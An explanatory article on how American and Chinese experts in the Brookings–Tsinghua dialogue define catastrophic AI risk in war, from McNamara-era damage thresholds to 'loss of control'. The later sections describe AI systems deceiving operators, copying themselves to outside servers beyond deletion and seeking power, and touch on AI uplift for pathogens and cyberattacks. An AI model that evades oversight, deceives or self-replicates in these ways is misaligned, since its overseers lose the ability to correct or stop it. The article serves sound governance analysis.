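# Catastrophic risk from advanced AI in armed conflict: definitions, causes and management

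## The basic terms and the experts who set out to define them

Catastrophic risk from advanced AI in armed conflict is the danger that the use or failure of artificial intelligence in a war or military crisis will cause destruction on the scale of a whole nation. "Advanced AI" means general-purpose models at or near the frontier of what developers can build, and AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out many steps towards a goal. Opinions differ on how much destruction counts as catastrophic. One group of American experts has set the threshold at permanent harm to a fifth of a nation's people, or the immediate loss of half its infrastructure or livable environment.

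Those experts belong to an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The United States and China lead the world in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and neither government trusts the other. Each team has written a glossary of the subject, and the differences between them are often as informative as the definitions.

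In Brookings' public webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at the Hoover Institution and belongs to the American team, explained how advanced AI differs from older military software. Guiding a missile's seeker head is a narrow task, whereas a general system might one day replace human judgement about whether to start a war or how far to escalate one. Narrow software still matters because a missile that hits the wrong ship can start a crisis, whatever kind of program steered it.

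### Where armed forces use AI

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists military uses of AI that include intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous movement and office work. In intelligence analysis, software sifts data from many sources and gives analysts a combined picture. In target recommendation, it also proposes what to strike, and in an autonomous weapon, it also carries out the attack.

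The same article cites the conflicts in Ukraine and the Middle East as recent demonstrations of AI tools in general. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and pointed to AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. But Chen was describing a rival's campaign, and "AI-directed" could mean anything from a program that listed targets for officers to approve to one that chose targets alone.

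Cyber operations are harder to see from outside. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, argues that AI speeds up the search for weaknesses in an opponent's software and lowers the skill an attacker needs. She makes this argument in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by her centre's AI project. She worries most that a government that finds an intruder in its networks may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

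The use of AI around nuclear forces extends well beyond the popular image of a machine that can launch weapons. Qi Haotian, who wrote the collection's chapter on military applications, describes AI as embedded at many points in large systems of people and machines, where it shapes the information leaders receive long before anyone makes a decision. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, The Straits Times reported. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the CISS collection, thinks a complete ban on AI in these systems is unrealistic and wants the two governments to seek red lines that both could accept.

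Qi sorts all these uses by level. At the tactical level of single weapons and units, he finds AI already widespread and its effects fairly contained, though they can spill over. Across a whole theatre of war, commanders use it to merge intelligence from different services and to assign fire, and the fighting may move too fast for them to follow. The strategic level involves nuclear deterrence. By this account, the danger of an application depends a good deal on the level at which it is used. The same image-recognition program does a very different job in a missile-warning centre than in an artillery battery.

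### Weapons, command and escalation

A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions to a commander, who still decides. One example is a program that ranks enemy radar sites by threat and leaves an officer to pick which to bomb. The American glossary, Brookings (2024), has no entry for the term, although it defines many related ones.

It does define an autonomous weapon system, in the US Department of Defense's words, as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that circles over a battlefield and dives on any vehicle matching a stored radar signature is an autonomous weapon even if an operator could call it off, because the American definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them.

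The Chinese experts went about it differently. In CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) they followed a working paper that their government submitted to the United Nations in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

- it carries a payload able to kill;
- no human intervenes at any point in the mission;
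- nobody can stop it after activation;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human prediction.

The circling drone with an operator at a screen lacks the third feature, so China's proposed ban would not cover it. American and Chinese diplomats could both sincerely condemn autonomous weapons and mean different machines.

Military staffs distinguish command from control. In the American glossary, command is the authority to tell someone what to do, and control is the act of telling them. Control needs communication, so the three are often abbreviated together as C3. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. It includes, for example, the satellite that picks up the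 heat of a launch, the command centre that checks the detection against radar, and the officer who briefs the president.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of military activity that crosses a threshold. The American experts call it intentional when the state meant to cross the threshold, and unintentional when the state did not intend or did not anticipate crossing it. They adapted both definitions from a RAND Corporation primer. A government escalates intentionally if it bombs an airfield on its enemy's mainland to show that it will widen the war. It escalates unintentionally if it jams a satellite to blind its enemy's artillery, unaware that the enemy also relies on that satellite for warning of nuclear attack.

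The government in that example intended the jamming but did not foresee what it would mean to the other side. Under the definition, a threshold counts if even one participant considers it significant, so a state can escalate by crossing a threshold it did not know existed. The definition also covers an act that crosses no threshold itself but provokes a response that does.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A submarine armed with nuclear missiles provides this ability as long as the enemy cannot find it. The American glossary also omits this term, but its definition of strategic stability is hard to follow without it. The glossary defines strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither actor has a rational incentive to use military force against the other first. Two rivals whose missile submarines would both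 survive a surprise attack are close to this condition with respect to nuclear war, because whoever struck first would still face nuclear retaliation.

The word "impermanent" matters there because a better sensor could end the condition without a shot being fired. According to the Chinese working paper, even a high degree of autonomy raises no humanitarian concern if it falls outside the sequence of finding, deciding and striking, as in a reconnaissance drone. That seems right under humanitarian law, but it is an incomplete guide to catastrophic risk, because a drone that never fires can still find the missiles a rival depends on for a second strike. Qi includes this kind of reconnaissance among the ways AI could unsettle deterrence.

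### A dialogue outside government

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are a Track II dialogue, in which former officials and experts from rival states meet and the results bind no government. Official talks are called Track I. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China centre, raised the scepticism about Track II talks that he had met in office and since. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a participant who once worked in government, replied that serving officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each question. Outsiders, he said, can explore where two policies might overlap while both governments keep "total deniability". The scepticism has some merit, because a government that can disown a finding can also easily ignore it.

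Chris Meserole, one of the founders on the American side, told the January 2025 Brookings webinar that the idea took shape around 2018. The program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, which convinced many people that AI was advancing faster than they had assumed, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. Meserole feared the usual spiral, in which each rival builds because the other is building, with almost no communication between the two about AI. He thought that starting with a channel between the two leading AI powers might do more than a global forum, because norms on nuclear non-proliferation had begun between the two Cold War superpowers and spread outwards.

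Xiao Qian told the same audience that the talks came about after Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who then chaired CISS, in July 2019, following a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum. The first round took place that October. CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that Fu spoke at the 12th round in February 2025, alongside the president of Brookings. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues.

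Colin Kahl, under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, had led the American delegation for a couple of years by the time of the webinar. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian has taken part from the beginning, and Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke at the 13th round in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). The teams meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute have funded the work. CISS (2026) reported that the 14th round, in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026, drew more than 40 people, who discussed loss of control, ways of grading AI risks and misuse by non-state groups.

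For the first few years the teams published nothing, and Meserole thinks the privacy helped, as did dinners. Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos on how it understood the technology, and he most valued the ones about the ways AI fails. He reasoned that if a country believes its rival doesn't know about those failures, it will expect the rival to rush ahead, which gives it an incentive to cut corners on safety itself. A memo showing that the rival does know about them removes that reason to cut corners.

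Schneider introduced scenarios, and later war games. She wrote them so that nobody could tell whether the country suffering the accident was China or the United States, which let people talk about a shared danger without defending their own government. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and she found that their differing choices revealed what each side feared.

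Nearly everything known about how well the dialogue worked comes from its participants. They say it built trust among themselves, which is believable, and Xiao Qian conceded at the webinar that tension between the governments had limited their progress. The dialogue's influence on policy is harder to judge. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans must keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The dialogue's members had already agreed on that principle, and Kahl spoke of the endorsement with pride, but both governments have large nuclear staffs and might well have reached it anyway.

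### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams found early on that they were using words such as "autonomous" without knowing what the other side meant by them. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they took up the first six terms, including autonomous weapons systems, lethality and human-machine interaction. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they chose to set out and compare the definitions each government's agencies had published rather than look for a lowest common denominator.

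Xiao Qian had a precedent for a single text. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022. It encouraged her, but she noted that it had taken ten years of difficult discussion. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote parallel glossaries, which took about six months from those first six terms to publication. Showing differences that a compromise wording would have hidden was probably a greater advantage than speed. As Xu (2025) reported in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the terminology, said that comparing definitions let the teams map where their perceptions of risk diverge, and that the point was to understand "why we define things differently".

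Some terms would also have been hard to merge. The Chinese team notes in the CISS glossary that "chain of command" has no exact Chinese equivalent, the nearest being "command relationship", and that "meaningful human control" is a scholars' phrase with no official military standing. The American entries rely heavily on Pentagon directives and dictionaries, whereas the Chinese team often had to turn to encyclopaedias, technical standards and its own reading of the academic literature. Schneider said at the webinar that the United States had already published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable public documents from China.

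Parallel entries show where the two sides define a term differently, but they do not resolve the difference. One of the dialogue's participants, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, has pointed out this drawback. The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 Jiang argued for a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two governments could not use the same language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

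Brookings published the first American edition on 30 August 2024 and added nine terms on 15 March 2025. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the additions came from the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, where the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and then each defined nine. One more American term followed on 20 January 2026. It was almost certainly "loss of control", since CISS posted its own paper on that term alone, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), on the same day.

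Neither glossary is official. The American experts borrowed from government publications where they could, but they don't present their definitions as authoritative and expect official policy to supersede them. An entry in either glossary is therefore good evidence of how a group of well-connected specialists understands a term, but much weaker evidence of how an officer in Washington or Beijing would interpret it in a crisis.

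## How much damage counts as catastrophic

The American glossary sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic and existential risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is permanent harm to at least 20% of a nation's people, or the loss of at least half its infrastructure or livable environment. Brookings requires the physical loss to be immediate, but it need not last. For existential risk, the same percentages apply to the whole world.

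The definition joins these losses with "and/or", so any one of them is enough. Neither entry mentions AI or war. An asteroid strike that killed a quarter of all Canadians would qualify, so anyone who applies the definition to AI must still show what AI contributed.

The entries don't specify a probability either, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a fifth of the population this decade both count as catastrophic risks. A defence ministry could use the definition to sort events by size, but to decide where to spend money it would also need to estimate how likely each event is.

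### A fifth of the people

With present populations, the 20% threshold works out roughly as follows.

| | Population | 20% of it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 342 million | 68 million |
| China | 1.4 billion | 280 million |
| Estonia | 1.36 million | 270,000 |
| World | 8.3 billion | 1.7 billion |

An attack that killed or maimed 280,000 Estonians would pass the population threshold, but one that killed or maimed 60 million Americans would not. A percentage makes sense if the concern is whether a nation can go on functioning, but less sense as a measure of human loss, because it gives an Estonian about 250 times the weight of an American.

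The 20% threshold is very high by historical standards. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly a seventh of its population, so those deaths alone would not have reached it.

Its wounded might have made up the difference, depending on what "permanently harm" means. The glossary doesn't explain the phrase, which presumably covers death and disabling injury and could also cover chronic illness or lasting psychological damage. The definition matters a good deal in a nuclear war. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, mentions a study in which injuries were roughly as numerous as deaths under certain assumptions. At that ratio, if half of the injured never recovered, an attack that killed 14% of a population would permanently harm 21% of it.

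How harm is spread across countries matters too. A disease that killed 5% of the people in every country would kill more than 400 million, several times the toll of the Second World War. It would still pass neither population threshold, because neither the world nor any single country would have lost a fifth of its people. A war that permanently harmed three-fifths of the people of India and China and nobody else would harm about 1.7 billion people. That is enough to meet the American definition of existential risk, although nearly 200 countries would be untouched.

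By the population measure, every existential risk is also catastrophic. If a fifth of the world's people are harmed, at least a fifth of the people in some nation must be harmed, because the global share is an average of the national shares and cannot be higher than all of them.

In most other writing, "existential risk" means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In the glossary, the American experts use the term for an event that could leave four-fifths of humanity unharmed, which many researchers would instead call a global catastrophe.

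### Half the infrastructure

The infrastructure threshold has no minimum duration. On 28 April 2025 the power grid of mainland Spain and Portugal failed. Trains stopped, and shops in many places could not take card payments. Engineers had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning, and very few people died. Yet half of each country's infrastructure was arguably unusable that day, which would be enough to meet the threshold.

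The existential definition also sets no minimum duration. Read literally, it would include a software fault that shut down half of the world's infrastructure for an afternoon. The experts almost certainly did not intend this, and a minimum duration of some weeks or months would exclude such cases.

It is also unclear what to count. One could measure infrastructure by its value, its capacity or the number of people it serves, and the answers would differ. Two hypothetical attacks studied by the Office of Technology Assessment illustrate the difficulty. In the first, Soviet planners could use only ten missiles, each with ten warheads, and had orders to do as much damage as possible to American energy production. The Office estimated that this attack would destroy 64% of US oil refining capacity and kill about 5 million people, a little over 2% of the population at that time. In the second,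 an American attack with ten missiles would destroy 73% of Soviet refining capacity but kill about a million people.

Whether that American loss meets the threshold depends on whether one counts only the refineries or also the infrastructure that relies on them. Refineries are a small part of a nation's infrastructure, which suggests that the loss does not meet it. But lorries, aircraft, farm machinery and many backup generators all run on refined fuel, and much of the remaining infrastructure would stop within weeks as stocks ran out. Even then, a loss that builds up over weeks may not satisfy the word "immediately" in the definition.

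The environmental clause is the least precise, because the glossary does not specify whether to measure land by area or by the number of people who depend on it. Nearly all Egyptians live in a strip along the Nile, so half of Egypt's livable environment is a far smaller area than half of Egypt. Floodwater or radioactive fallout could make that strip unusable without affecting most of the country's land.

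### Assured destruction

Brookings cites page 175 of *How Much Is Enough?* by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, first published in 1971, for both definitions. Both men had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and Enthoven had run it. The book covers how the United States decided what weapons to buy.

According to a summary in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, US officials decided that their nuclear forces would be sufficient if they could destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry. Enthoven and Smith called this a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and accepted by the president, Congress and, apparently, the public. The American glossary also uses 20% for people and 50% for physical damage, but it refers to "infrastructure" and "livable environment" instead of industry.

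Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara's criterion was called assured destruction. In a December 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he gave American nuclear forces two tasks. Assured destruction was the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China "as viable societies" even after a well-executed surprise attack on the United States, and was meant to deter any deliberate attack. Damage limitation was the ability to reduce American losses if a war happened anyway, by shooting down missiles and bombers, destroying them before launch, or building shelters.

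The distinction between assuring destruction and limiting damage mattered because the military services wanted more weapons than McNamara was willing to buy. He wrote that once the United States could assure destruction, any further offensive weapons had to be justified by limiting damage at home. The Air Force wanted a new bomber that would cost 8.9 to 11.5 billion dollars over five years. McNamara's staff calculated that after a Soviet first strike, the missiles already authorised could still kill 105 million people and destroy about 78% of Soviet industry. Sending the existing bombers as well would add 10 to 15 million deaths but only one or two percentage points of industrial damage. He therefore saw no need for a new bomber to assure destruction, and the percentages served partly to limit spending.

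McNamara wrote that the question of how much destruction was needed to deter "cannot be answered precisely". He did not claim to have derived his figures, but thought it reasonable to assume that killing a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry would end the country as a national society, and that this would be intolerable to any industrialised nation.

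His staff then calculated what a given number of warheads would do. They assumed one-megaton warheads aimed at cities to kill as many people as possible, and a projected Soviet population of 240 million in 1970. The table below gives their results for a Soviet Union with only its existing fallout shelters, alongside the later estimates in Enthoven and Smith's book.

| Warheads delivered | People killed, 1964 memorandum | Industry destroyed, 1964 memorandum | People killed, Enthoven and Smith | Industry destroyed, Enthoven and Smith |
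|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 19% | 65% | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 28% | 74% | – | – |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | – | – |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% | – | – |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% | – | – |

As the number of warheads increases, industrial damage rises steeply at first and then almost stops rising. Soviet industry was concentrated in large cities, and the hundred largest held 64% of industrial capacity but only 24% of the people. After destroying those cities, an attacker would have to use each further warhead on a smaller one. According to the Department of Defense memorandum, the targets beyond about 850 warheads would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Going from 400 warheads to 800 increased the share of industry destroyed by only three percentage points. These diminishing returns explain why planners saw little reason to pay for many more warheads, though not why a quarter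 of the population was the right figure.

The results also depended on civil defence. If the Soviet Union had built fallout shelters for everyone, 400 warheads would have killed 21% of its people instead of 28%.

A similar calculation for the United States gave the opposite result. A hundred Soviet warheads, which the planners assumed were ten times as powerful, would have killed 42% of Americans and destroyed 39% of industry. The memorandum attributed the high death toll mainly to the concentration of Americans in large cities, and less to the warheads' greater power. Where a country's people live and work therefore affects which threshold it reaches first.

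The criterion of the 1960s required the loss of both people and industry, but the American glossary joins people and infrastructure with "and/or", so either loss is enough. In the 1964 estimates for the Soviet Union, about 100 warheads would have met the industrial part of the old criterion, but killing a fifth of the population would have taken slightly more than 200. If we treat industry as a rough stand-in for infrastructure, the glossary's wording roughly halves the size of the attack that counts as a catastrophe.

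### What would deter an enemy

The official percentages changed during the 1960s. *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting* (Payne, 2023) quotes an earlier version in which McNamara spoke of 30% of the Soviet population, 50% of its industry and 150 of its cities. The December 1964 figures were a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry, while Enthoven and Smith reported 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that 400 weapons would destroy over a third of the population and half of the industry. For the same number of weapons, the 1964 table shows fewer people killed and more industry destroyed. He was estimating the effects of an attack rather than setting a new requirement, and the weapons averaged somewhat more than a megaton, but even the estimates were plainly not settled.

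Keith Payne (2012), a longstanding critic of the doctrine, complained of its "apparent mathematical precision", but McNamara had admitted the uncertainty to the president.

 The admission tends to drop away when later writers borrow the figures.

The larger problem is that the criterion was meant to answer how much damage would deter an enemy, and that amount can change with the enemy's situation. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a critique of the idea that a small, well-protected missile force would be enough to deter, had already pointed out that Soviet leaders would weigh an attack against their alternatives. If they believed they would lose far more than 10 million people by waiting, the prospect of losing 10 million might not stop them from striking. In a calm year, the prospect of losing one large city might be more than enough to deter the same leaders.

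The level of damage needed to deter depends on the crisis, while a society's ability to recover depends on factors such as its food stocks, its hospitals and whether its government survives. McNamara connected the two when he wrote that losses on this scale would end the Soviet Union as a national society. But he presented this as a reasonable assumption, and the Soviet Union had survived losing a seventh of its people twenty years earlier.

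The Department of Defense memorandum set no number of American deaths at which a war became a catastrophe. McNamara wanted instead to weigh the cost of each programme against the lives it would save. The memorandum estimated that a large Soviet attack would kill 163 million of 210 million Americans if the government spent nothing more on protection, and that spending 5 billion dollars on civil defence would reduce the toll to 120 million.

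Assured destruction later became better known as mutual assured destruction. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the word "mutual", and hence the acronym MAD, to Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, one of McNamara's critics. The American experts may have had good reason to borrow from this history, since nuclear planners know the figures and losing a fifth of a population would undoubtedly be a disaster. But there is no evidence here that societies collapse once losses pass 20%, so the threshold is best read as a round number for damage on the scale of a nuclear war.

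### Lower thresholds in law and research

Other definitions set a far lower threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The American glossary's threshold for the United States, measured in people, is more than a million times as high.

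The California law also counts harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful American military operation that went wrong because of an AI system would not count, however many people it killed. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The governor negotiated changes before she signed it.

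These laws set low thresholds because they are meant to make companies plan for dangers and report them. A company that had to consider only events on the scale of 68 million casualties would have almost nothing to report.

Researchers on global catastrophic risk often use a figure in between. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2008 that an event that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would count as a global catastrophe. Ten million people is about 0.12% of the current world population and 3% of the US population. A war that killed 10 million Americans would therefore be a global catastrophe by their standard but fall well short of the glossary's national population threshold.

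The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, instead groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. These categories describe how harm arises, so an error that kills one patient and an error that starts a war could both be malfunctions.

### What could do that much damage

A large nuclear war could reach the American threshold. The Office of Technology Assessment compared several government estimates of deaths from a full Soviet attack on the United States. Without civil defence, they ranged from 105 million to 165 million, roughly half to three-quarters of the US population in the late 1970s. Much of the difference came from whether the weapons exploded in the air or at ground level, where they produce more fallout. If people used existing shelters near their homes, the lowest estimates fell to between 76 and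 85 million, more than a third of the population.

An attack on nuclear forces alone would probably not reach the population threshold. In the estimates that the Office of Technology Assessment collected, strikes on American missile silos would kill between 1 and 10% of the population, and strikes on Soviet silos at most 4%. The outcome depends on whether the attacker also targets cities. These estimates count only deaths from the attack itself. Some climate modellers expect smoke from burning cities to ruin harvests around the world, and the resulting famine could kill many more people in countries that took no part in the war.

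AI could raise the chance that someone uses nuclear weapons, for example by passing a false warning to a president or by making one side fear for its submarines, but it would not make the weapons more powerful. The United States and Russia each deploy well over a thousand strategic warheads, and outside estimates put China's stockpile at 600 or more. Most modern warheads have a yield of less than a megaton, so the tables of the 1960s don't apply directly, but the arsenals are large enough to cause catastrophic damage.

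An engineered pandemic differs because AI might increase both the probability of an attack and the damage it did. No natural pandemic of modern times has killed or permanently harmed close to 20% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza probably killed about 50 million people, less than 3% of the world. If a disease infected 60% of a country, a third of those infected would have to die or suffer permanent harm for the total to reach 20% of the population. Few diseases both spread easily and kill a third of their victims, and governments would respond with quarantines and vaccines while the disease spread.

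The fear is that a designer could give a pathogen properties that seldom occur together in nature. A general AI model could help someone with little training follow laboratory procedures and work out why an experiment failed. Specialised biological models could propose changes to a pathogen that even an expert would not have found. The designer would still need materials, equipment and tests, and a pathogen that works in a dish may not spread among people. It is uncertain how far AI lowers these barriers, and nobody can safely test the whole process.

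States also have a strong reason to avoid using such a weapon in war, because a disease that spread well enough to harm a fifth of the enemy's people would be likely to reach their own. This reason is weaker for a government that has secretly vaccinated its population, and it would do little to deter a terrorist group that wants to kill indiscriminately. A military laboratory could also release the disease by accident, even if its government never intended to use it.

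Attacking infrastructure is the easiest way to meet the literal definition. Bombing can do it, and so in principle can a cyberattack. Disabling half of a country's infrastructure at the same time is difficult, however. Power companies, railways and water utilities use different equipment and software, so an intrusion that works against one may be useless against another. Preparing hundreds of intrusions used to require hundreds of skilled people. AI agents could do some of this work on many targets in parallel.

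An attacker can avoid some of this difficulty by concentrating on electricity. Water pumps, mobile phone masts and petrol stations stop when the power fails and their backup supplies run out. But how long the failure lasts matters more to the people living through it than how much stops at the start. Operators can often restart an undamaged grid within a day, as they did in Spain and Portugal, but if an attacker destroys large transformers, replacing them can take a year or more. A blackout of one afternoon meets the American wording, even though most people would forget it within a year. A long winter blackout could kill enough people through cold, thirst and untreated illness to count as catastrophic by any of these definitions.

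### Wars below the threshold

One objection to the high threshold is that it excludes harm AI can already cause in war. Armed forces use AI to help select targets, and a mistaken recommendation can kill a family in an apartment building. Such deaths fall far below a threshold of 68 million Americans or 280 million Chinese, so a government could say that it took catastrophic risk from AI very seriously while doing nothing about the civilians its own targeting software put in danger.

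Even very destructive wars can fall outside the definition. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power stations over several winters, leaving millions of people without heat and light. A strict reader of the American wording could still decide that the campaign was not a single "event", and that the damage was never "immediate" because it accumulated over years while engineers repaired some of it.

The best argument for a narrow definition is that it gives rivals something they can agree on. American and Chinese officers plan for a war against each other and are unlikely to agree on which targeting methods are acceptable in it, but neither side wants to lose a fifth of its people. The laws of war already protect civilians in conflicts of any size, so an agreement about catastrophic risk does not have to. It can address nuclear weapons or pandemics even if the two governments have not agreed on how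 to fight.

This reply is persuasive as long as the threshold describes the outcome that both sides want to prevent, but it would be a mistake to use the threshold to decide which incidents deserve attention. A drone that sinks a patrol boat might kill twenty sailors, too few to count as catastrophic even under the California law. If the boat's government believed the attack was deliberate and fired back, the sinking could start a war that passed every threshold in the glossary.

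## Definitions based on loss of control

One can also define the danger from AI by what people can no longer do, regardless of the damage. Under this definition, a drone that sinks a patrol boat is alarming if its operators could not call it off, even if every sailor survives. The American and Chinese teams each define loss of control without setting a minimum number of casualties or a minimum cost.

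Brookings defines loss of control as "a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Its experts say this could happen, for example, if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, or if it can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. The definition isn't limited to these causes, so a drone that loses its radio link to its operator would also count.

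The Chinese definition comes from Li Qiang (not the premier of the same name), who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. His paper for CISS says an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if "humans are unable to exercise effective oversight and intervention over its operation". Either condition is enough, so a system that doesn't operate as intended is out of control even if an operator can switch it off at once. The table applies both definitions to hypothetical cases.

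| Case | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A targeting program mistakes a ferry for a warship, and an officer notices and overrules it | No | Yes |
| An AI agent copies itself to outside servers, and nobody can delete all the copies | Yes | Yes |
| A drone loses its radio link and flies home as programmed | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally |
| A chatbot explains to a terrorist how to make a nerve agent | No | Yes |
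| A government uses AI to plan a nuclear attack, and the software works perfectly | No | No |

Loss of control is a poor guide to how much damage an event will do, since the drone that flies home does no harm, while the nuclear attack could kill more than a fifth of a nation. Engineers can test for it, though, by checking before a war whether an operator is able to stop a system. Any estimate of the chance that the system will harm 68 million people is mostly guesswork.

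The American team distinguishes loss of control from two related ideas, controllability and governability. Controllability is the ability to understand, regulate and manage how a system decides and what it produces. Governability, which comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, requires engineers to build a system that does its job, detects and avoids unintended consequences, and lets people switch it off if it misbehaves. A drone built without an off switch is ungovernable, but its operators have not lost control of it as long as it obeys them.

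### Control as the starting point

Li found no established definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese writing. He therefore defines control first and counts anything short of that standard as loss of control. He takes from a general dictionary the idea that control means being in charge of something and keeping it within bounds. He adds, from a 2024 work on command and control technology, that the person in control must be able to evaluate the thing clearly and accurately and correct its course accordingly.

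Li's standard for control depends on evaluation as much as correction. An officer with a working off switch is not in control by this standard if he has no idea what the software is doing, because he then has no reason to use the switch.

The weakness of this approach is that it depends on how much control is enough, which Li does not specify. His paper ends with a graph that relates risk to the level of control and marks "absolute control" and "loss of control". The graph suggests many levels of control between these two, but the definition treats every case as either control or loss of control.

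He distinguishes between a system ceasing to work according to rules or human intentions and people losing the ability to operate and manage it. The two often happen together, but not always. The targeting program in the table misbehaves while its officer stays in charge. Conversely, developers might lose access to the servers an agent runs on, and the agent might still spend months doing exactly what they hoped it would.

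According to Li, loss of control typically appears as abnormal operation or behaviour. This is true of most machines, but a system able to deceive its operators could behave normally while they were watching. That is a good reason to name deception in the definition, as the Americans do.

### What Li takes from China's safety framework

Li relies heavily on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes national cybersecurity standards, released it on 15 September 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework is not binding, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, a powerful regulator, guided the project. Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks it could preview future technical standards and perhaps regulations.

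Li quotes the framework's account of how AI might escape human control altogether, in which a system makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, replicates itself and becomes self-aware, then seeks power and competes with humanity for control. China Daily also reported the warning about self-awareness.

The Americans mention self-replication and self-improvement but leave out self-awareness, which seems sensible. A program can copy itself without being self-aware, as computer viruses do. Testers can check whether a model is able to copy itself to another machine, but they have no agreed test for self-awareness.

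Li's core definition does not include deception, but Chinese officials have addressed it. In 2024 TC260 told providers of generative AI to be cautious with any model able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) includes the passage among the statements it collects.

A January 2025 draft from China's standards committee TC260 also proposed new standards on loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The next month, the government published a revised National Emergency Response Plan that lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Li's wording may therefore resemble future rules for Chinese companies. However, TC260 writes mainly for companies and civilian regulators, so its language does not apply directly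 to a warship.

Li also includes "behavioral loss of control", a term from a 2025 white paper on AI agents for cases where an agent leaves its planned course and causes unpredictable physical consequences. This may happen because the agent's objective function, the quantity it tries to maximise, does not match what its makers wanted, because it manages its resources badly, or because its behaviour drifts as it evolves. The restriction to physical consequences is strange for a paper on international security. An agent that corrupted the data in a rival's missile-warning network might damage nothing physical, yet it could do more to start a war than one that crashed a truck.

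### Terrorists and weapons knowledge

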